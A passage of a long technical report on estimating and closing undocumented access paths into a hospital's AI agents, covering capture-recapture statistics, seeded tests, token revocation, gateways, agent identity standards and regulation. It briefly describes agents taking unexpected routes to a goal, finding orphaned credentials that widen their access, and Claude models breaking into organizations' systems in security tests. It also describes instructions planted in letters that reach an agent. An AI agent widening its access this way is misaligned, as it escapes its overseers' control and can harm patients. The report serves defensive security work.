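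The formula is named after the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen, who studied plaice in a fjord in the 1890s, although *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines a claim that he never used it. Laplace had already used a similar method to estimate the population of France. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how statisticians now compare overlapping official records to estimate how complete a register is, a problem close to the hospital's.

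*Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (Zander, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) used the method to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. The researchers sent test messages to every allocated address and collected more addresses from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and a gaming platform's logs. They observed 714 million addresses in use and estimated the total to be at least 950 to 1,090 million. Private servers did not appear in any of their sources, so the estimate leaves them out.

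Software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, reports that the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for two proofreaders in 1975. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing it to software inspections. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how they tested it on four requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 real defects from the document's own history that had been put back before the inspection.

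Later tests suggest that two searches are too few for a reliable estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates of the number of defects were substantially too low.

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many access paths into AI agents an organization has missed. The hospital would be using a method developed in other fields, without evidence of how accurate it is for agents.

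### The hospital's estimate

The simple formula is biased when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects most of this. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ paths, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the hospital, this gives (61 × 46 / 31) − 1, or 89.5. The estimated variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

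which is 61 × 46 × 30 × 15 / (31² × 32), or about 41. The standard error is the square root of that, 6.4. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 77 to 102 paths. The hospital has found 75 of these, so between 2 and 27 are missing if the assumptions hold.

Schwarz advises against using this simple interval routinely, because the true uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. Calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale gives 78 to 103, a change that makes little difference here. Schwarz also warns that any such interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for errors from failed assumptions, which may be much larger.

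Once the hospital has entered all 75 paths, its inventory covers an estimated 84% of the working paths (75 / 89.5), with a range of about 73% to 97%. Because the total of 89.5 is itself an estimate, the hospital should always report the range along with the percentage.

This percentage counts every path equally, so missing a path that can rewrite the system prompt lowers it no more than missing a path into a note-taker. The hospital could make a separate estimate for paths that can change standing instructions, but there may be too few of them for a reliable one. Schwarz relays a recommendation that the overlap contain more than seven items.

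The share of paths a log covers also differs from the share of traffic it covers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a common formula for coverage, the Good-Turing formula 1 − f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of categories seen only once. If a log holds 10,000 requests to the agent and 20 callers appear exactly once, the formula gives 99.8%, which is roughly the chance that the next request will come from a caller already in the log. A supplier could truthfully report that figure while dozens of dormant paths remained unknown.

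### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose 20 more paths exist that neither log can record, such as scripts that run on personal accounts and home networks. The hospital would still count 60, 45 and 30, and still estimate a total of 90. The true total would be about 110, outside the 95% interval, and coverage would be 68%.

The estimate can also be far too low when both logs can record every path but find some much more easily than others. Imagine that 120 paths exist, half of them easy to find and half hard. Within each half, the two searches are independent. On average, they would find:

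| | Easy paths | Hard paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| In the identity logs | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| In the network logs | 37.5 | 7.5 | 45 |
| In both | 28.1 | 1.9 | 30 |

The totals match the hospital's counts exactly, but 45 paths are missing instead of 15. The overlap is large because both searches find the same easy-to-find paths. If the hospital could tell the two groups apart, it could estimate each separately and add the results. Zander and colleagues did this by country, type of network and other features. The hospital might separate connected apps from home-made scripts, but that works only if it has found enough scripts to compare.

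*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) treats such a result sensibly. It compared two methods of selecting relevant markets, which found 49 and 56 with 30 in common, and estimated a total of 91 from the overlap. Because the two methods probably tended to find the same markets, the paper used the estimate to diagnose their failures rather than to count all relevant markets.

Missed matches push the estimate up. For example, the identity logs might list an app by its client ID while the network logs list it by web address. If the hospital fails to match five of the 30 shared paths, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 107. Wrongly treating two different paths as the same one lowers the estimate. The hospital should match paths by an exact identifier where it can, and test uncertain matches by hand.

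Paths also appear and disappear between searches. In the earlier model of unapproved tools, 15% of them might disappear each month while new ones replace them. An estimate based on two searches a month apart would then be about 18% too high, because some of what the first search found would be gone by the second. The hospital can avoid most of this error by using logs from the same week.

### Adding a third search

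A second search helps estimate how many access paths the first one missed, and a third can show whether the first two tend to find the same paths. The third search needs to work differently from both, because if it missed the same paths, it would seem to confirm a bad estimate.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this on a related problem, counting the AI agent actions missing from every log. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while two logging systems failed and restarted together, so both lost many of the same actions. A separate program kept the true count. Chapman's formula, applied to the two logs, gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

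Theodoro also had a record of the final state of the systems the agents had worked on. This record misses any action that a later one undid, but logging failures do not affect it. Merging the two logs and comparing them with the final state raised the number of runs in which the interval contained the true count to 250 of 277. A wider interval, which allowed for logs losing many actions at once, contained the true count in 269 runs.

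These figures come from one experimental setup, and they exclude 23 of 300 planned runs that had technical problems. If those runs count as failures, the best method succeeded in 90% of runs. Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. The hospital therefore has to judge independence from how each search works, including which systems its logs pass through and what could make all the searches miss the same path.

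For its third search, the hospital could choose one in three departments at random and trace every path there by hand, using interviews, invoices, code and staff machines. Schwarz explains that the formula can still work when the first search favors some items, as long as the second is a random sample of everything. The hospital's two logs, merged into one list of 75, can serve as the first search, and the hand search as the second.

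Suppose the team finds 40 paths in these departments, 25 of which were already on the list, so the logs had revealed only 63% of them, well below the 84% the hospital had estimated. Chapman's formula now gives (76 × 41 / 26) − 1, or about 119 paths, with a rough interval of 97 to 141. The real uncertainty is greater, because paths cluster in departments and one busy laboratory could change the result. Paths that belong to no department, such as a vendor's support token, need a separate search.

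A statistician could also keep the three searches separate and fit a log-linear model. Each path found has one of seven patterns, such as "in both logs but not found by hand", and the model uses the seven counts to estimate how strongly each pair of searches is linked. The eighth count, of paths that no search found, is unknown, so the statistician has to assume something about how all three searches interact, and the data cannot test that assumption.

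### What a lower bound can claim

A more modest approach is to estimate the smallest total that fits the results. Anne Chao's estimator uses the number of paths that exactly one search found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) gives a version for m searches that found S different items altogether:

S + [(m − 1) / m] × f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

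Suppose 45 of the hospital's 90 known paths turned up in only one search, 35 in two and 10 in all three. The formula gives 90 + (2/3) × 45 × 44 / 72, or about 108 paths.

If each path's chance of detection is the same in every search, the true total should on average be at least this large, however much the chances differ between paths. Paths that no search can find only make the true total larger, so this still holds if they exist.

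The hospital can therefore report that it has probably missed at least 18 paths, but the estimator gives no upper limit. Even the lower bound can be too high if each search specializes in a different type of path, because most paths will then turn up in only one search even if few are missing. The hospital's searches do differ, so it should treat 108 as a rough minimum.

### Planting test paths

The hospital can also test its search directly by planting harmless access paths, called seeds, and counting how many the search finds. One seed might be an app with permission to read an empty calendar. Another might be a script on a laptop that sends a fixed sentence to a model and runs a harmless command. Every seed needs written authorization, an owner and an expiry date, and none should be able to reach real patient data. Somebody outside the search team should keep the list of seeds.

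The US Census Bureau tried something similar during its 1990 count of people living on the street. *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method* (Martin, Laska and colleagues, 1997) describes how researchers placed 60 observers in each of four cities and 127 in New York. The observers dressed to blend in, then reported whether census workers had counted them. The paper traces similar ideas to a proposal by Mills to plant errors in computer programs.

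The bureau declined to judge the coverage of its count from these reports, partly because it was unsure they were accurate. Some observers could not tell whether a census worker had counted them from a distance. The hospital can avoid this problem by checking whether each seed appears in the search results.

Suppose the search finds 15 of 20 seeds. The estimated detection rate is 75%, but with so few seeds the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If the same search found 75 real paths, and real paths are as easy to find as seeds, the estimated total is 75 / 0.75, or 100. Using the ends of the detection-rate interval instead of 75% gives totals from about 82 to 147.

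A perfect score leaves less doubt, but still a good deal. If a search misses each path with probability q, independently of the others, it finds all n seeds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 seeds and a miss rate of 14%, that happens about 5% of the time. A hospital that finds 20 out of 20 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that its search misses no more than about 14% of such paths. Smaller claims need many more seeds:

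| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Seeds needed, all found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the search misses one seed, ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 473 seeds. A hospital with about 100 real paths is unlikely to plant several hundred false ones, and if it did, searchers would soon learn to recognize them. It could use a program to create 299 copies of one script, but a search that finds one copy will probably find them all. The result would be strong evidence of how well the search finds that script, but almost no evidence of how well it finds other paths.

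The bigger difficulty is that seeds may not resemble the real hidden paths. Staff can plant only the kinds of path they think of, and a real path may be missing from the inventory because nobody thought of it. Seeds are also new, so their approval is still in the logs, while the record of a five-year-old connection may have expired. If seeds are easier to find than real paths, the hospital will overestimate its coverage.

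The choice of seeds can determine the result. Canale and Soulis's detector would have found every seed resembling the 12 agents in their main test, and none resembling the three agents they built around its known weaknesses.

Eick and colleagues used real past defects, which suggests a better source of seeds. The hospital can recreate paths that it or others found by accident, such as the former transcription service's token or an example agent with no channel. Paths found by a routine search are less useful because the search is already known to detect them. The hospital should also plant some seeds that look old and are rarely active, and ask for others from someone who builds agents but doesn't know how the search works. It should report the results for each type of seed separately, since an auditor can learn little from "15 of 20" without knowing what the 20 were.

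## Closing paths and keeping the record current

The transcription service still has a working token nine months after its contract ended. An administrator could delete the grant in seconds, but any clinic that still relies on the service would stop receiving notes, and if somebody has misused the token, some of the evidence might be lost with the grant.

### The order of work

The path first needs an owner to decide what happens to it and respond if something breaks. The person who approved the grant is the obvious candidate. If that person has left, the head of the department that used the service can take over. If nobody accepts within a day, the security team should own the path temporarily, so that the search for an owner doesn't become a reason to leave it open.

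The owner then judges the path's authority, using the same ranking as the inventory. If the transcription token can add notes to patient records, which both clinicians and the staff agent read, the owner should deal with it before a forgotten app that reads one person's calendar.

The next step is to copy the logs before anyone changes anything. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), requires an agent's audit log to record, among other things, the agent's identifier, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action and the decision, the time, and any revocation with its cause. The hospital's logs may lack some of these, but the owner should save whatever exists, along with the grant's scopes.

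The owner can then restrict the path, for example by removing write permission, while asking who uses it. After that, the hospital revokes the token and tests that it no longer works. The entry stays in the inventory, marked as closed, with the date and the test result. If the same client ID turns up in an export next year, the reviewer will know that the path is open again.

If somebody is misusing the path now, the owner should copy the logs and revoke the path within the hour, though even that may be too slow. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes an intruder who logged in through Drift, apparently started an export from Salesforce and sent a deletion request, all within a minute. Software from Foulger's employer, the security vendor Darktrace, suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person's approval.

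The hospital should therefore decide in advance which paths software may suspend without human approval. Wrongly suspending the note-taker would be a nuisance, but mistakenly cutting off test results could delay treatment. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the organizations that raised "machine-speed revocation" and related measures with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

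### Revoking at once or shutting down on trial

When nobody knows what depends on a path, the hospital can suspend it for a set period and watch what fails. Suspension blocks requests just as revocation does, but an administrator can undo it in minutes. To restore a revoked path, somebody would have to approve a new grant, and the vendor might have to set up the connection again.

A trial suspension is the wrong choice if someone may have stolen the token, because restoring access for a clinic would also restore it for the thief. The hospital should revoke such a token immediately and issue a new one to anyone who turns out to need it. That person will have to explain what the access is for, and the hospital can record the explanation in the new inventory entry. On platforms that cannot suspend a single grant, the hospital has to choose between revoking it and leaving it open.

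A trial shutdown has to be long enough to catch infrequent jobs. If it starts at a random point and lasts d days, it has a d/T chance of catching a job that runs every T days, as long as d is no greater than T. A one-week trial would catch a monthly job 23% of the time and a quarterly one 8% of the time. The hospital should first look for rare uses in a full year of logs, if it has them, and then suspend the path for at least five weeks to cover a monthly cycle. It should start the trial on a weekday morning and tell the help desk. If the path might carry anything urgent, staff need to have another way to deliver it before the trial starts.

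A lack of complaints during the trial shutdown is weaker evidence that a path is unused when the software involved is an agent. A conventional program that loses its connection usually stops with an error, but an agent may try another tool or answer without the missing data. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, warns that agents can take unexpected routes to a goal and may find orphaned credentials that widen their access. Somebody should therefore check the agent's log for failed calls and for tools it began using after the shutdown, as well as waiting for complaints.

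### Why revocation can be incomplete

Clicking "Revoke" usually cancels one grant on one platform. Other access may survive:

| What may survive | Why it still works | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An access token already in use | The receiving system does not check with the issuer | Keep calling with a test token and time how long it takes to fail |
| A token obtained in exchange for the old one | Another system accepts it separately | Repeat the call at each system further along |
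| A copy of a key | Someone deleted the key from a file, but the issuer still accepts it | Call with the old key from a different machine |
| A duplicate connector | Two people, or two platforms, connected the same vendor | Search every export for the vendor's client IDs, then check whether its product still receives new data |
| Old settings in a backup | Restoring the backup brings them back | Restore it to the test copy and repeat the closing test |
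| An account created through the path | It has its own password or key | List every account and key created while the path was open |

A system that checks each access token with the authorization server will detect a revocation unless it reuses an earlier answer. For systems that don't do this, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues suggests the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which sends subscribers notices such as "session revoked". A system that receives a notice must stop using the cached token. Subscribing is optional, so the hospital should ask each vendor whether its product subscribes, then measure how long a revoked token keeps working and record the result, for example "refused after 52 minutes".

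The tester needs to confirm that each call works before the path is closed. Otherwise, a later refusal may only mean that the tester mistyped the address. The hospital doesn't have the transcription service's token, so it can ask the service to attempt a harmless request and then look for the refusal in the hospital's log. If the service says it tried but the log shows nothing, the request may have gone through another connection.

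Copies of keys are hard to find because people leave them in many places. NIST mentions configuration files, notes and logs. The hospital doesn't need to find every copy if the issuer cancels the key itself. But some issuers keep an old key valid for a while after replacing it, so the test should continue until that period ends.

The Drift theft is an example of the last row. Foulger reports that the attacker created at least one new user account in early September, about two weeks after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. Foulger does not name the system, reports little activity afterward, and interprets the account as a way to get back in without the stolen tokens. Logs also showed unusual changes to access keys.

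Restoring a backup can reopen a closed path months later. If the hospital restores its integration settings on December 10 from a November 1 backup, it may bring back every connection it removed between those dates. It should keep the closing tests and rerun them after any restore, starting with the paths it closed after the backup date.

### A registry or a gateway

A registry is a list in which teams declare their agents and paths. It is cheap, and no requests pass through it, so a fault in it cannot stop a ward from working. It can also describe sources that no technical control would recognize, such as the physicians whose letters the records office accepts. But it depends on people declaring what they build, and NIST notes that agents running on staff machines under local accounts are hard to keep in a central registry.

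A gateway can check every request sent to the agent, and every tool call the agent makes, against the registered paths and refuse any that don't match. A team that forgets to register a new program will find out on the first day, because the program won't work.

| Path | Registry | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Bed-management endpoint | Listed if the team declares it | Refused until someone registers it |
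| Analyst's script, using the analyst's own login | Missed unless the analyst declares it | Missed if the script can reach the records system directly |
| Note-taker reading the manager's calendar | Missed unless the manager declares it | Missed, because the vendor's servers call the calendar provider |
| Edit to the system prompt in its database | Listed if someone traced who can write there | Missed if the edit does not pass through the gateway |
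| Mistaken instruction in a discharge letter | Listed as a class of writers | Passed through as the result of an approved tool call |

Neelou and colleagues propose a middle option called a behavior certificate, which lists the tools, files and commands that an agent may use. Software running with the agent enforces the list. An organization could inspect an agent and sign a certificate for it. This makes a declaration partly enforceable, but the analyst's script would run without a certificate.

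The gateway's main drawback is that everything stops when it fails. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such gateways, failing independently, would be down at the same time for about half a minute a year. But they will often share settings, so one bad update could stop both.

During an outage, staff will want a way around the gateway, and an emergency bypass can easily become another undocumented path. The hospital should set up the bypass beforehand, record it in the inventory, and give it a credential that expires within hours. It may decide to let the agent look up appointments during an outage but not change them.

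A gateway also concentrates risk. It may hold the credentials for every tool, so an intruder who controls it could use them all. Its administrators also gain the ability to instruct every agent behind it. If the gateway logs full requests, the log will contain a great deal of patient information.

A gateway can also hide the caller's identity. Kasselman and colleagues explain that gateways often end one encrypted connection and begin another, which breaks the link to the original caller's certificate. The scheduling system may then be able to identify only the gateway. The agent can avoid this by signing each request with its own key, so that the signature stays with the request when the gateway forwards it. The receiving system still has to reject signed requests that someone has copied and resent.

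None of this protects a tool that also accepts direct calls. If the hospital routes the staff agent through a gateway but leaves the agent's old service-account key active in the scheduling system, anyone with a copy of the key can access that system directly, and the gateway won't log it. ServiceNow had a similar problem. Its newer interface required an account, but the same agents could be reached through the older interface without an account.

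The hospital can close direct routes to the scheduling system by canceling the old keys and accepting only new ones issued for use through the gateway. It can also set the system to accept connections only from the gateway's address. This network rule still helps if someone copies a new key, but it may be impossible for a vendor's cloud service that accepts connections from anywhere. For tools that can change patient records, the hospital should use both measures where it can. To test them, an engineer calls the tool directly from the agent's machine, first with the old key and then with the new one. The tool should reject both calls.

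A sensible arrangement is to register every access path and put the most powerful tools behind a gateway. Its log can automatically fill in the registry's "last use" field, and the requests the gateway refuses will show which undeclared paths people expected to work.

### Separate identities for agents

A gateway can restrict a tool to the staff agent only if it can identify that agent. NIST argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A fixed API key doesn't identify an agent, because it works for anyone who has a copy.

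NIST's work on agent identity and authorization is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper, ask how organizations should issue and revoke agents' keys and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. They propose a demonstration project for agents inside an enterprise and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, and a draft project description is yet to come. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".) Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security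 Considerations*, report that commenters in a separate NIST consultation widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

Organizations can already give programs separate identities with the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which Kasselman and colleagues call "widely deployed and operationally mature". SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks evidence about a program, such as which platform is running it, before issuing a credential. It then gives the program a unique name and a short-lived credential with its own private key, and renews the credential and key automatically. The hospital can close a path by stopping renewal and waiting for the credential to expire. However, a long SPIRE outage would also stop the agents that depend on it.

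A SPIFFE credential identifies the program that is calling, but not who asked it to call. Suppose the nurse asks the staff agent for a medicine order, the staff agent passes the job to a pharmacy agent, and the pharmacy agent calls the ordering system. The evidence available to the ordering system depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | What the ordering system can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
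| SPIFFE credential | The pharmacy agent is calling | Who asked it to |
| Access token naming an agent and a user | The pharmacy agent has authority to act for the nurse | Whether the staff agent was involved |
| Token with a nested list of agents | The authorization server's account of the earlier agents | Whether each of them really took part |
| Chain signed by each agent | Each agent signed its own step | Whether the order matches what the nurse asked for |

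The draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers the second row. The token names the agent in one field and the user in another, and the receiving system must consider both. A log could then read "pharmacy agent, for the nurse" instead of just the nurse's name. However, the nurse may have approved this access weeks ago, and the token would look the same if the agent used that access at 3 a.m. because of a sentence in a letter.

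For sensitive actions, the draft requires the authorization server to confirm the approval, for instance by sending a notice to the nurse's phone. A click in the agent's own window is not enough. In the ServiceNow demonstration, such a notice would have gone to the real employee rather than the impostor. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, so the hospital should save these notices for actions such as changing the system prompt.

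An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and by September 9 the group's version had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, an earlier proposal to identify the specific agent when asking for a user's consent, has expired.

The third row comes from IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published standard that lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can name the current agent and, nested inside that entry, the agents before it. The standard calls earlier agents "informational only" and forbids systems from using them in access decisions. The ordering system could therefore record that a request came through the staff agent but could not refuse it for that reason. A program can also make the exchange using only the nurse's token. It then impersonates the nurse, and the new token may not list any agents. The hospital should ask its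 vendors which kind of exchange they use.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the signed chain in the last row. In its strongest form, each agent signs a statement about its step, and the authorization server links that statement to a running record of the earlier steps. An auditor can later check who took part if the server has kept the signed statements. The receiving system can also consider earlier agents in its decisions if the chosen version reveals them. This is an individual proposal, so the hospital cannot expect its vendors to support it yet.

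Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a valid chain does not make a request's content safe. The chain also includes an agent only when that agent uses a token to act on the next system. If the note-taker leaves a note in a shared folder and the staff agent reads it, the note-taker does not appear in the chain, even if its note prompted the order. The inventory's list of who can write to each source is still the only record of that influence.

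### Events that must update an entry

An identity system can show that an agent's credential is valid while the inventory entry beside it is months out of date. The hospital should link the entry to events that are likely to change it:

| Event | Where the hospital can learn of it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New consent | Identity system's log | Scopes, owner and whether an entry exists |
| Changed tool list | Fingerprint no longer matches | New tools, new wording and the credential behind each tool |
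| Edited prompt | Prompt store's change log | Who made the edit, through which route, and whether it gives anyone more authority |
| Model update | Supplier's release notes | Whether the agent still passes earlier tests |
| Vendor update | Release notes and list of add-ons | New interfaces and features that are on by default |
| Staff departure or new job | Personnel system | Entries the person owns, keys they created and agents using their login |
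| Contract end | Purchasing system | Every grant, key and account the vendor holds |

Each event should create a task for the owner, with a deadline. The inventory can update some facts automatically, such as the date of last use, but it should not update the tool list this way. If the scheduling supplier adds a tool that deletes appointments, an automatic update would record it as though somebody had approved it.

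Handling staff departures is easier to automate. Booth and colleagues list the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) as a candidate standard. Programs use it to create, update and remove accounts across several systems. When someone leaves, the organization could automatically remove their account and flag their agents for review. Removing the agents automatically would be risky, because a ward may depend on one of them.

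Some changes, such as a team losing interest in a trial, produce no signal, so expiry dates are the fallback. If an entry is reviewed once a year and a change is equally likely at any time, the change goes unnoticed for six months on average. Quarterly review cuts that to about six and a half weeks, which is more reasonable for paths that can edit standing instructions. Where possible, the credential should expire on the same date as the entry, so that the path closes even if the owner forgets the review.

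### Measures and how people can game them

The time from creation to entry measures how quickly the hospital adds new paths to its inventory. Suppose it records nine new paths after two days each and then finds a tenth that is 400 days old. The median is still two days, but the average rises from two days to almost 42. A team judged on the average could get a better score by not looking for old paths, or by entering the discovery date as the creation date. The hospital should take creation dates from platform logs where it can, report old discoveries separately and praise the people who make them. The calculation leaves out paths that nobody has found, so a short time doesn't show that the inventory is complete.

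An entry should count as having a living owner only if the owner still holds the named post and has recently confirmed responsibility for the path. If 80 of 100 entries have a living owner, a manager can raise the share to 100% by deleting the other 20 while their paths still work, or by naming the head of IT as owner of all 20. An auditor can look for unusually long lists under one name, then ask a few owners what their paths do and how they would close them. A deleted entry should count against the team unless a test shows that its path is closed.

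The time to confirmed revocation should run from when someone first reports the path until a test shows that it no longer works. A team can make this time look shorter by starting the clock when it opens a ticket, stopping it when an administrator clicks "Revoke", or closing dozens of harmless, unused grants in an afternoon while leaving a difficult vendor token open. If the measure includes only finished cases, that token won't count until the team closes it. The hospital should therefore report powerful paths separately and show the age of the oldest one still open. It should also report trial shutdowns in their own column, or staff will have a reason to skip the five-week wait and revoke a path that a clinic still uses.

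## Judging completeness in high-stakes deployments

An assessor may have two weeks to judge an inventory that took a year to build. That is too little time to repeat the searches behind it, so the assessor has to decide whether the organization's evidence supports its claim of completeness. The more harm an agent can do, the more the exact wording of that claim matters.

### The evidence to ask for

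| Evidence | How to check it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor graph | Compare a sample of arrows with live permissions, in both directions | Routes through systems that nobody examined |
| Independent searches | Ask what could make all of them miss the same path | Paths that none of them could detect |
| Seeded-test results | Ask who chose the seeds, and get results for each type | Kinds of path that nobody thought to plant |
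| Revocation records | Repeat a few of the closing tests | Access that an intruder created elsewhere |
| List of what nobody could inspect | Compare it with the contracts and the graph | Systems that the organization has never heard of |

Auditors check a warehouse's stock list in two directions. They look on the shelves for items picked from the list, which tests whether the list is accurate, and look on the list for items picked from the shelves, which tests whether it is complete. An assessor who checks that inventory entries are correct also needs to test for missing ones, by exporting the accounts that can write to the prompt store and looking for each one on the instructor graph.

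One missing account disproves a claim of completeness. If 20 randomly sampled accounts all appear on the graph, it could still be missing about 14% of all accounts, the same as after a perfect score on 20 seeds. The prompt store probably has few enough accounts to check every one.

The list of what nobody could inspect is often the most useful document. The hospital's list should include the vendor's support system, the scheduling supplier's hosting company and employees' personal devices. A blank list should worry an assessor more than a long one, because every organization depends on something it can't inspect.

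### "We found no others" and "others cannot work"

When an organization says it found no other undocumented access paths, it is only reporting what its search found. A better search gives stronger evidence that none remain, but it can't rule out a path that nobody knew how to look for.

To support the claim that "others cannot work", the hospital has to say which system it means, list that system's entry points and show that each one rejects unregistered callers. For example, it might claim that no program can change an appointment except through the gateway. The assessor can test this in an afternoon by repeating the hospital's direct calls to the scheduling system. If any of them succeeds, the claim is false.

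The scheduling system may have five access points, while thousands of people can influence what the agent asks it to do, so the claim about refusal is much easier to check. The claim still depends on the hospital having found all five access points and everyone who can change the access rules. It also doesn't cover a forged discharge letter, which reaches the agent through an approved connector.

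Some refusals are stronger than others because they are enforced outside the agent, where a changed prompt doesn't affect them. A grid operator can send sensor readings to an agent through a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. Nobody can send a switching command back through it, whether or not they are in the inventory. A bank can set its payment system to require a second person's approval above a certain amount, whichever agent submits the payment.

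AI laboratories have a harder time judging whether a list of access paths is complete because researchers often change the connections between machines, and agents write some of the software. The security tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems relied on an untested claim that the test machines were offline.

### What the rules require

Passing a legal audit is weak evidence that an inventory is complete, because few rules seem to require a list of who can instruct a model. Six well-known texts show what such rules require instead.

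The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or keep critical infrastructure safe. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed those duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that they now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices follows a separate timetable. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

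The original 2024 text of the EU AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to document how the system interacts with other software and to design it to log events automatically. An organization that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require either of them to list everyone who can edit the system prompt. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and AI developed solely for scientific research. The hospital's agent may not be high-risk if it only moves appointments, but drafting medicine orders could make it a medical device, so the hospital needs legal advice.

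The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It requires them to keep a register of all contracts for technology services, including subcontractors that support critical functions, and to document their IT assets and how these connect. A bank's register should name the company behind its agent, but it need not show which of that company's employees hold a support token. It could also omit a tool used without a contract, like Context.ai at Vercel.

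The 2023 version of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for organizations to have a way to inventory their AI systems, with resources that match their risk priorities. The accompanying playbook suggests that the inventory include contact details for the people involved with a system. Those details help when something breaks, but the people listed may be a small fraction of those who can give the system instructions.

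In 2022 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Directive 23-01, which requires federal civilian agencies to search automatically for networked devices every seven days. Other organizations could copy this schedule. The directive does not cover short-lived software containers or cloud services that another company manages, where many AI agents run. It also does not bind hospitals, banks or the military. CISA sometimes replaces its directives, so an assessor of a federal agency should confirm that this one still applies.

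Governments have also begun to publish advice about agents. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, summarizes joint guidance from 2026, which covers risks from privileges, configuration and suppliers and recommends gradual adoption with human oversight. Koch reads the guidance as implying that organizations should inventory their agents, which suggests that it does not specify in detail what an inventory should contain. After the unauthorized access to Mythos, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center advised public bodies to secure remote access immediately, then examine their dependence on outside software providers and improve their asset inventories within 30 to 90 days.

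In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for AI in industrial control. The agencies ask operators to find out from suppliers what AI their products contain, and to keep people responsible for safety decisions.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Systems | Suppliers | Instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or later | Yes | Partly | Only the people who oversee the system |
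| DORA | Law for EU financial firms | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes | As a source of risk | Contact names suggested |
| CISA directive 23-01 | US federal civilian agencies, unless replaced | Networked devices | No | No |
| Joint guidance on agents | Advice | Implied, according to Koch | As a source of risk | None in Koch's summary |
| Principles for industrial control | Advice | Yes | Yes | No |

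None of the six texts appears to require a list of who can instruct a model. This supports the suspicion that such rules are rare, though six texts are too few to establish it. Ordinary security standards do require part of such a list. NIST's catalog of controls for federal systems requires agencies to specify each system's authorized users and their privileges. A hospital that followed it would list the three administrators of the prompt store and should find the deployment account. It would not list the physicians whose letters the agent reads, because they have no accounts. The assessor should therefore ask for an instructor graph even if no regulator requires one.

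### The access a vendor keeps

A model's developer can influence an agent without holding any key to the customer's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this influence for Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users. The table compares Claude Gov with an ordinary commercial service, which the hospital is likely to use.

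| Possible influence | Claude Gov, according to the court | The hospital's service |
|---|---|---|
| Alter or stop a model already in use | Anthropic cannot | Whoever runs the model can |
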